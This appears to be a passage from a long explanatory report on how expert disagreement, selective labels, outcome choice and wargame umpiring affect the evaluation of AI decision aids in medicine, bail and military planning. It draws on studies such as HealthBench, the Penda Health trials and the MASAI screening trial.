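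Under this model, a radiologist who reads 100 such X-rays has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If nine in ten experts agree on every X-ray, the chance is 99%. Someone who guesses at random can expect to score 50% on either set. On the split X-rays, the expert's expected score is only 10 points higher than the guesser's, so a short test could easily rank them in the wrong order.

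Elangovan and colleagues checked the model against a public set of 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had marked each X-ray for nine findings, and the majority's answers formed the reference standard. Three other radiologists were scored against that standard. They matched it about 95% of the time when all five agreed, and 63% of the time when the five split 3 to 2, close to the predicted 60%.

The same X-rays show how split votes can hide a weak system. One of the nine findings was whether the image showed a support device, such as a pacemaker or a breathing tube. The table compares the radiologists with Gemini 3, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real devices a reader found with the share of the reader's "yes" answers that were right.

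| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The model trailed the radiologists by 26 points of accuracy on the clear X-rays but by only five on the split ones, where it had a higher F1 score. That higher score means very little, because the panel's majority saw a device in 58% of the 50 split X-rays, so a program that answered "yes" to all of them would have had an F1 of 0.73, also above the radiologists' score.

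Elangovan and colleagues think that earlier claims of expert-level performance on this dataset may have the same explanation. In detecting an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's F1 was two points below the radiologists' overall, but 35 points below on the unanimous X-rays. This example is weaker than the support-device one because only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

Rare findings lower the expected score further, even when experts mostly agree. Suppose a majority of experts calls 10 of 1,000 X-rays positive and the other 990 negative, and a radiologist agrees with them on 90% of the X-rays in each group. She flags nine of the 10 positives and 99 of the 990 negatives, so only nine of her 108 positive calls, or 8%, count as correct. A low score on a rare condition may therefore reflect its rarity more than the reader's skill.

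The coin-toss model estimates what a typical expert would score, and a system can score higher. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain X-ray abnormal. A typical radiologist matches the majority of a very large panel 60% of the time, while a system that always gives the more popular answer matches it every time. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which models beat people on uncertain cases, with an F1 of 67% against 57%, and suggest that chance could explain such results. But a system trained on thousands of doctors' answers may just be good at predicting what most doctors will say. It would then score above every individual expert without knowing more medicine than they do.

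### HealthBench's checklists

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well language models answer health questions, scores replies against checklists instead of a single right answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply should do or avoid and is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points the reply earns divided by the maximum possible.

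Suppose a parent asks about a toddler's fever. The checklist awards 8 points for listing the signs that call for urgent care and 5 for asking the child's age, and deducts 6 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A reply that lists the signs but recommends aspirin and doesn't ask the child's age earns 2 points out of 13, or 15%.

The checklist makes the graders' reasons visible, but someone still has to decide what goes on it. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted the criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another, and without linking them to graded medical evidence. The fever example doesn't show why the warning signs should be worth 8 points and the aspirin only 6. HealthBench guards against individual preferences with a smaller group of "consensus criteria". According to *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes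 Better Deep Researcher* (2026), a consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians reviewing that conversation agree that the criterion is relevant.

OpenAI also had physicians check whether actual replies met these consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts, from 186 physicians. Each case was one reply judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They answered "yes" 77% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is a little under 0.4.

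Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the variation in these verdicts. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4% of it. Differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8%. Neither kind of difference explained the remaining 81.8%.

Only part of that 81.8% is disagreement. The statistical model had no term for the reply itself, so the figure also includes variation that arises because some replies meet a criterion and others do not. Judging by how often pairs of physicians disagreed, this variation seems to make up a little over a quarter of the unexplained part. The rest is still more than half of all the variation, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not trace it to medical specialty, the wording of the criteria or a few eccentric graders. When they removed the votes of seven outlying physicians,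 the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

They did find one clue. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge is itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

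Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference. This may be because the graders only had to decide whether a reply had, for instance, admitted that the answer was uncertain, and two doctors can agree on that even if they disagree about the treatment.

A trial team can fix missing information by adding the patient's age, medicines and test results to the case before anyone grades it. But the gain may be small, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some conversations also leave facts out deliberately to test whether the system will ask for them. Physicians disagreed most about this group, in 30% of cases, and adding the facts would make that test impossible.

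Part of the disagreement may come from physicians who would not give the same verdict on the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal but not cancerous cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so its data cannot show how common this inconsistency is.

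### When experts hold different principles

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their differences, then rated eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5. Reliability for a single rater was still between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the quality. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

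In interviews afterwards, the three experts described a good reply differently. One first asked whether the reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by driving them away. The third looked for awareness of the person's culture and circumstances, and was the strictest.

The effect was clearest in the ratings for "boundaries", which covered how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. The strictest psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. The safety-minded psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. That psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two marks gives those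 163 replies a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist gave them.

Adding raters would make this average steadier. By the formula above, the study's pooled ratings would reach a reliability of 0.95 with about 52 psychiatrists. But the score would still depend mostly on how many people with each outlook the trial team happened to recruit.

Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that better instructions could not have removed the disagreement seems too strong for the boundaries ratings. If the form had asked "Does the reply state that it comes from an AI?", the psychiatrists would almost certainly have agreed. They would still have disagreed about whether a reply *should* state it, but the trial team could have settled that question openly before the grading began. The study also had only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show how common each outlook is.

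The format may also help explain why individual graders mattered so little in HealthBench and so much here. HealthBench's physicians answered narrow yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for a personal philosophy of care. Physicians' philosophies still affect the result, but earlier, when they write the criteria and decide how many points each is worth.

### Talking until everyone agrees

Adjudication is how experts who disagree arrive at one answer. They may discuss the case until they all agree, or a senior colleague may decide. Krause and colleagues compared discussion with a simple majority vote. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs for diabetic retinopathy, then reviewed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

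The majority vote had missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease that the consensus identified. When the specialists looked together, they could identify the cause of many disagreements. One of them might have overlooked a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, or mistaken a speck of dust on the lens for one.

The choice of standard changed how well the software scored. Krause and colleagues scored it by the probability that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one.

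| System | Score against the majority vote | Score against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Sharper images seemed to account for most of the improvement when the model was scored against the majority vote, but they accounted for less than half when it was scored against the consensus. By that second measure, the team's other changes to the model were more important. A developer who relied on the majority vote could have stopped improving the model too early.

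Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, which is why Krause and colleagues adjudicated only a small fraction of the images they used to develop the model. Another objection is that specialists can reach agreement through discussion and still be wrong. The official grading scale did not settle how to grade some of the photographs, so the three specialists worked out more precise definitions of their own. Three other specialists might have defined the grades differently. Elangovan and colleagues similarly argue that a senior adjudicator's answer should count as one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have chosen differently.

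Adjudication is therefore most useful when one expert has overlooked something that the others can point out. If Jafari's psychiatrists had talked until they agreed, they would probably have compromised on their principles, and the record would not have shown their disagreement.

### Keeping the disagreement in the score

The alternative is to keep the disagreement in the reference standard. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, for software that names skin conditions from photographs. In one of their examples, six dermatologists looked at the same spot, and their leading suggestions were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If a trial team records only the top answer and hemangioma narrowly wins, a system that answers hemangioma gets full marks even if it never mentions melanoma.

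Stutz and colleagues instead use the six opinions to generate many plausible versions of the answer key, some with hemangioma at the top and some with melanoma. They score the system against each version and average the results. One of their models listed three conditions for this spot but left out melanoma, and it was right in only 70% of the versions. A model that listed both hemangioma and melanoma was right in all of them. Over the whole dataset, at least a quarter of the cases were uncertain in this way, and a model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the version of the key.

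The drawback is that the trial team must decide how far to trust the dermatologists. If it assumes that they are very reliable, the versions hardly differ and the uncertainty seems to disappear. If it assumes that they are careless, almost any answer becomes plausible. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust from the data, so they reported results for a range of levels. Using a different statistical method also reduced the share of versions in which the model that left out melanoma was right, from 70% to 52%. Both methods assume that the dermatologists make their mistakes independently.

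Separate scores for unanimous and split cases, as in the table of support devices above, are easier to understand, and Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting them. A reader can then see whether a system fails where the right answer is clear. The drawback is that every case needs several opinions, and the groups can become very small. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, in order to compare each dermatologist with colleagues who had seen the same photographs. All three had found the images good enough to grade in 318 cases, and the researchers could reconstruct who had given which diagnosis in only 78.

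Separate scores also encourage readers to concentrate on the unanimous cases. Doctors need the least help with these, and a unanimous panel can still be wrong. A decision aid might be most valuable for the patients about whom specialists disagree.

A trial team can also compare the system with the whole range of experts, as Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) propose in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*. They had seven resident physicians read 360 medical conversations and suggest up to three diagnoses for each. They then divided the system's agreement with the physicians by the physicians' agreement with one another. A result above 1 means that the system agrees with the physicians more than they agree with one another.

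The ratio depends heavily on which agreement rates are used. The strict version divides the system's average agreement with physicians by the average agreement between physicians. The version that Kopanichuk and colleagues call optimistic divides the system's best agreement with any physician by the worst agreement between any two physicians. Suppose pairs of physicians agree between 40% and 70% of the time, averaging 55%, and a system agrees with individual physicians between 30% and 45% of the time, averaging 38%. The system's strict score is 38/55, or 0.69, which is poor, but its optimistic score is 45/40, or 1.13, which passes.

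The optimistic version only requires the system to be less of an outlier than the panel's most unusual member, who may be unusual because of incompetence. If a trial team adds a careless physician to the panel, the lowest agreement between any two physicians falls and every system's optimistic score rises. The strict version is harder to distort, but it also becomes easier to pass as the experts agree less. A trial that uses either version needs separate evidence that its experts are competent, such as their scores on cases where a laboratory test later settled the diagnosis.

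## Can what happened afterwards show that the advice was right?

Outcome-based grading scores a recommendation by what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient was alive a year after an operation. Doctors will rarely disagree about that, even if they disagree about whether she should have had the operation. This kind of grading seems to avoid most of the problems with expert panels, since nobody has to vote or adjudicate and the same measure applies to doctors and machines.

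But chance affects outcomes, and nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. Someone also has to decide which outcome to count.

### Good and bad luck

People find it hard to ignore luck when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

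The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher when the outcome was good 44% of the time, and higher when it was bad 9% of the time. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

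A reviewer who doesn't know what the doctor knew can reasonably treat a death as some evidence that the doctor overlooked something. To rule out such inferences, Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also thought less of a man who took the certain $200 if they learned he would have won the $300.

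These were small experiments on students, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first one with 692 people recruited online and again got the main result, that outcomes affected the ratings.

Counting outcomes instead of using graders removes the graders' bias, but outcomes still depend partly on luck. Suppose 100 patients have the bypass operation, and it is the right choice for all of them. About eight will die, so a trial team that graded each decision by its result would mark about eight good decisions as mistakes. Outcomes become informative when the team compares groups, such as 100 patients who had the operation and 100 similar patients who did not. This comparison requires data on what happens to patients when their doctors choose the other option.

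### The patients nobody tested

Often the information needed to judge the advice doesn't exist. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital with chest pain. Doctors test 200 of them for a blocked artery and find 60 blockages. A trial team later uses a decision aid to see which 200 of the 1,000 patients it would have recommended for testing.

| Who would have tested the patient | Patients | Blockages |
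|---|---|---|
| Doctors and aid | 120 | 48 |
| Doctors only | 80 | 12 |
| Aid only | 80 | Unknown |
| Neither | 720 | Unknown |

If the team uses only the 200 patients with results, the aid seems to have missed 12 of the 60 blockages and the doctors none. The doctors could not have missed any on this measure, because a blockage counts only if they tested for it. The aid might have found others among the 80 patients whom only it would have tested. With the same number of tests, it would have found more blockages than the doctors if more than 12 of those 80 patients had one, and fewer if fewer than 12 did.

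People see an outcome only for the action that was taken, a problem known as selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives examples from lending, school admissions and bail. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan, and a court cannot see whether a defendant it held in jail would have committed a crime if released.

The team cannot assume that untested patients resemble tested ones with similar records. A doctor may have skipped a test because the patient looked well and not recorded the reason. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that researchers can correct only for the factors they observe. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the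 records leave nothing out. For example, if doctors never test patients under 30, no correction can show how many of them have blocked arteries.

In some fields most of the outcomes are missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of recovery for 2,497 patients whose hearts had stopped. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. In many such cases doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. A model trained on these deaths will largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

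For these patients, more than half of the total, the standard was therefore expert opinion. Three to five experts had reviewed each case and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Shen and colleagues scored models separately on the known outcomes and on how well they matched the experts' estimates. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give quite different forecasts for the others. Adjusting their own model to match the experts more closely generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes.

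De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest filling gaps with experts' decisions, but only where the experts agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests such a method in simulations of a child-abuse hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides the call needs investigation. The method did best in every case except its "failure mode". However, experts who agree may all be missing the same thing.

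### Ways to recover missing outcomes

Trial teams can use the fact that some doctors test more than others. Suppose a hospital's rota sends 1,000 similar patients to each of two doctors. One tests 400 patients and finds 80 blockages, and the other tests 100 and finds 35. The team takes the first doctor's 400 tested patients, whose results are all known, and uses the aid to select the 100 it would have recommended for testing. If those 100 include 45 blockages, the aid has done better than the second doctor with the same number of tests.

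The comparison assumes that the rota, not the severity of the illness, decided which doctor each patient saw. It may also make the aid look better than it is, because the first doctor had already ruled out 600 patients, perhaps by noticing things that the aid cannot detect, and the aid might have wasted some of its 100 tests on those patients. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) mentions several studies that compare decision-makers with different decision rates, such as strict and lenient bail judges.

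Another method uses past records to estimate what would happen if everyone followed the aid. Suppose 100 patients have the same age, symptoms and test results, and the aid recommends drug A for all of them. Their doctors gave it to only 20, of whom 15 recovered. Researchers count each of the 20 as five patients, and so estimate that 75 of the 100 would have recovered on drug A.

This works only if the doctors chose the 20 for reasons unrelated to the patients' chances of recovery, apart from what the records show. If they gave drug A to the patients who looked strongest, 75 is too high. If they never gave drug A to patients of this kind, there are no outcomes from which to estimate how the rest would have done. A team can instead train a model on the known outcomes and use it to predict the missing ones, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021)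 does, but this assumes that the same pattern holds among patients whose outcomes nobody saw. Shen and colleagues consider such assumptions hard to justify after cardiac arrest, because doctors' forecasts, and bedside signs that may not be in the records, affect whose outcome becomes known.

Randomising needs fewer assumptions. If a computer picks at random which patients get the test, and there are enough patients, the tested group will resemble the untested one, even in ways that nobody recorded. But a judge cannot lawfully jail people at random, and a doctor who suspects a heart attack will not leave the test to chance. Trial teams can more easily randomise who sees the aid's advice and leave the decision to the doctor or judge.

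### Choosing what to count

Even complete and accurate outcome data can measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with serious health needs. It ranked patients by the expected cost of their care, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more.

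The algorithm predicted costs well. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A trial that compared the algorithm's predictions with later bills would have found it accurate. The error came from the choice to use cost as a measure of need.

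Every outcome measure involves a choice like this. Counting only deaths would ignore any hearing loss in the violinist with suspected meningitis, and counting missed organisms in the MYCIN trial favoured doctors who prescribed several drugs at once. Combining several outcomes avoids relying on just one, but then someone has to decide whether a second clinic visit should count as much as a hospital stay.

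### What a randomised trial measures

Many tests of language models in medicine use past or invented cases. A randomised trial can show what happens to real patients when their doctors have the aid, which is usually what a hospital wants to know before buying it. But the trial doesn't show how often the advice was right.

Suppose an aid gives excellent advice, but doctors ignore it whenever they disagree with it. Their patients will do no better than anyone else's, and the trial will correctly find that the aid doesn't help. Bad advice might even improve care if each alert made the doctor read the chart again. In *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have changed judges' rulings on bail and sentences only slightly, if at all. That could be because the advice was poor, because it told judges what they already knew, or because they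 disregarded it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to learn more from such trials. They ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must deposit money (cash bail) or can go free on a promise to return to court. A risk-scoring algorithm recommends one or the other. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

They count cash bail as correct if the person would otherwise have missed court or committed a new crime, and release as correct if not. The records show mistaken releases but not mistaken demands for bail, because nobody sees how someone required to post bail would have behaved without it. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

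| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 150 | 130 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 590 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 280 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would behave well if released. The judge released 600 of them without the advice and only 590 with it, so the advice must have led to cash bail for 10 more. It therefore prevented 20 mistaken releases and caused 10 mistaken demands for bail. The researchers still don't know how many mistaken demands for bail the judge made in either group, but they know the difference between the groups.

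Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the advice removed a net 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases, but the gain disappears if needless bail is twice as bad as a mistaken release.

The method assumes that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case doesn't change how the judge handles the next. A judge who learned from the algorithm would break the second assumption. To reduce that risk, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked only at the 1,891 first arrests. They found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the advice was available.

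They could say less about how the algorithm would have done alone. The records show who was right when the algorithm recommended bail and the judge released the person, but not when the algorithm recommended release and the judge demanded bail. The second kind of disagreement occurred in 9.4% of the cases that the judge decided without seeing the advice. Either the judge or the algorithm could have been wrong in each of these, so with data from this half of the trial alone, the difference between their error rates could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Adding data from the other half narrows the range.

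Even so, the algorithm's error rate for violent crime was significantly higher than the judge's. It recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, including for many people who did nothing wrong after their release. These were interim results, and Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their definition of a correct decision, which is based only on what people would do if released without bail. Cash bail therefore counts as correct even for someone who would have offended with or without it.

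### Two trials in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its decision aid, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice.

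*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to have the tool with 49 assigned to work without it, over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded a sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing that the study was about AI. In the main study period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

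Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

Other patient data from the study were harder to interpret. Of the patients given a drug the physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate drugs. Korom and colleagues think patients went elsewhere when they felt they had not been given the medicine they needed, whether or not they needed it. If a trial had used visits to other clinics as its outcome, unnecessary prescriptions might have improved its results.

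The physicians' ratings have weaknesses too. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained a treatment error, with a kappa of 0.22. They also graded the notes rather than the visits, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, partly because the tool asked for more detail. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped analyse the results.

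A second, more independent trial followed within days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,347 patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem.

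Expert judgement was part of this outcome as well. Safety problems included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so two physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event, and if they could not agree, a third decided. None of the reviewers knew whether a patient's clinician had used the aid.

| | Physicians' ratings | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 13% fewer treatment errors with the aid | 3.8% not feeling better with the aid, 4.3% without (not significant) |
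| 2026 trial | 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan with the aid | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the aid, 2.0% without (not significant) |

Failure rates in the 2026 trial were slightly higher with the aid, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The adjustment mattered because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the aid and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The margin of error ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the aid may have prevented a fair number of failures or none.

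Better ratings might not lead to visibly better outcomes, for several reasons. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If treatment errors were as common in the 2026 trial's control group as in the 2025 study's, at most about one error in 28 can have led to a treatment failure. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

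Clinicians also didn't always follow the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians had followed 20% of them in full, 57% in part and 23% not at all. In the 2025 study, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% after Penda fixed delays in the alerts and began coaching clinicians to act on them. The underlying model didn't change. The 2026 trial added no such incentives to act on the alerts.

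Sometimes an outcome shows that a particular alert was right. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician named Njeri, who referred a child to a specialist after a prompt from AI Consult. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. But a single case like this doesn't show how many alerts sent healthy children to specialists, or how many sick children the tool missed.

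### Cancers found between screenings

Breast cancer screening is another case of selective labels. After a mammogram, doctors do further tests only on women whose images look suspicious, so nobody knows at first which of the other women have cancer. Some of these missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. A trial team that waits can count these interval cancers and recover some of the missing outcomes.

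The Swedish MASAI trial used later cancer diagnoses to assess AI-supported breast screening in a study of 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. For half the women, according to Lund University, an AI system scored the images for risk, assigned them to one or two radiologists based on the score, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

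HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and the screening met that standard. The result is useful because the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

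The result is weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes it as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But the rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With numbers this small, the true effect could plausibly range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 19% more.

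Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening had found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. Epocrates lists the difference as statistically significant. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer cancers found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need. Both kinds raise the sensitivity score. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many of each there were.

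An interval cancer does not prove that the advice about that woman was wrong, either. A fast-growing tumour may have been invisible on the mammogram, or may not yet have existed. Because the AI both sorted the images and marked suspicious areas, the trial cannot show how much each function contributed to the results.

### When outcomes are rare, slow or unobtainable

The outcomes that matter most are often too rare to measure. In the 2026 Penda trial, 14 patients with the aid and 17 without it died or went into hospital. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 60,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a 25% fall in such events, and more if clinicians differ in skill. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100,000 patients in total to detect modest differences, and decided not to extend their trial. They consider it an open question what a trial of a general-purpose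 aid in primary care should measure.

Trials that measure common outcomes, such as whether a patient feels better after a week, need fewer patients but may miss the benefit. If an aid helps a clinician notice high blood pressure, it might prevent a stroke 10 years later, but a two-week follow-up won't detect that. A trial that waited 10 years, though, would be evaluating software that nobody used any more. Even the Penda trial, which enrolled patients between April and July 2025, appeared only in mid-2026. Agweyu and colleagues warn that its results apply to the version they tested and that newer models will probably do better.

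Outcomes usually can't show whether a war plan was right. Nobody carried out the plans in the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment against a real enemy, so the 97% score for the best machine-made plans could not have been based on results in battle. Even a real war would provide little evidence, because a commander can carry out only one plan, the enemy reacts to it, and nobody can fight the same battle again with the rejected plan. A hospital can compare thousands of patients, but a military staff may have only a handful of wars to learn from, all fought in different circumstances.

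## Who keeps the score in military exercises, wargames and simulators?

Armed forces need to know whether a plan works before a war, so they test it in exercises, wargames and simulators. In an exercise, real units move but nobody shoots to kill. In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and the forces exist only on a map or a screen. A simulator is a program that calculates how aircraft, ships or soldiers would move and fight. In all three, someone has to supply the results that would otherwise come from fighting a real enemy. If a trial team scores a decision aid against those results, the results become the trial's reference standard.

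### How a move gets its result

Suppose a decision aid recommends an unusual air attack. The plan is to fly cheap decoy drones along the coast so that the enemy switches on its radars to track them, then destroy the radars with missiles. Nobody has tried this against this enemy. Ruling on what happens next is called umpiring, and there are four common ways to do it.

In free umpiring, the umpire, usually an experienced officer, decides what happens. The umpire might rule, for example, that decoys trick two of three radar crews into switching on their radars and that missiles hit one radar. This method can handle any plan that a player can describe, but the result depends on what the umpire finds believable. Another officer might rule that the radar crews would never fall for the decoys.

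Fixed rules leave less to the umpire. A table might give each missile four chances in six of hitting, and the players roll a die. The same rules apply to both sides, and another team can repeat the game. However, the designer wrote the rules before anyone thought of this plan. If the rules don't mention decoys, the drones either do nothing or count as something else, such as ordinary aircraft.

A computer model uses fixed rules to simulate the same battle thousands of times. This gives a probability of success instead of a single result that may be due to luck, but the probability depends on the programmers' assumptions. Suppose a conventional attack works 40% of the time, while the missiles in the decoy plan work 75% of the time if the enemy's radars are on and never if they are off. If the programmers assume that the enemy switches the radars on 80% of the time, the decoy plan works 60%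 of the time and is the better choice. If they assume 40%, it works only 30% of the time and the conventional attack is better. Running the model more times will not show which assumption is right.

Software that searches for the best plan makes this problem worse. If it tries thousands of plans against the model, it will tend to pick those that the model overrates. A free umpire might notice that a plan works only because the simulated radar crews never learn from experience.

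The fourth way is to let the players argue, which wargamers call a matrix game. The player with the decoy plan explains why it should work, the others explain why it should fail, and the umpire weighs the arguments, often with the help of a die. This suits new plans because their supporters have to give reasons. But it also favours whoever argues best, and a language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any plan.

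Real events often mix these methods. The U.S. Air Force says the simulation in the DASH experiments could not fully handle weather, so staff added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. This practice is known as "white carding".

### What validity can mean before a war

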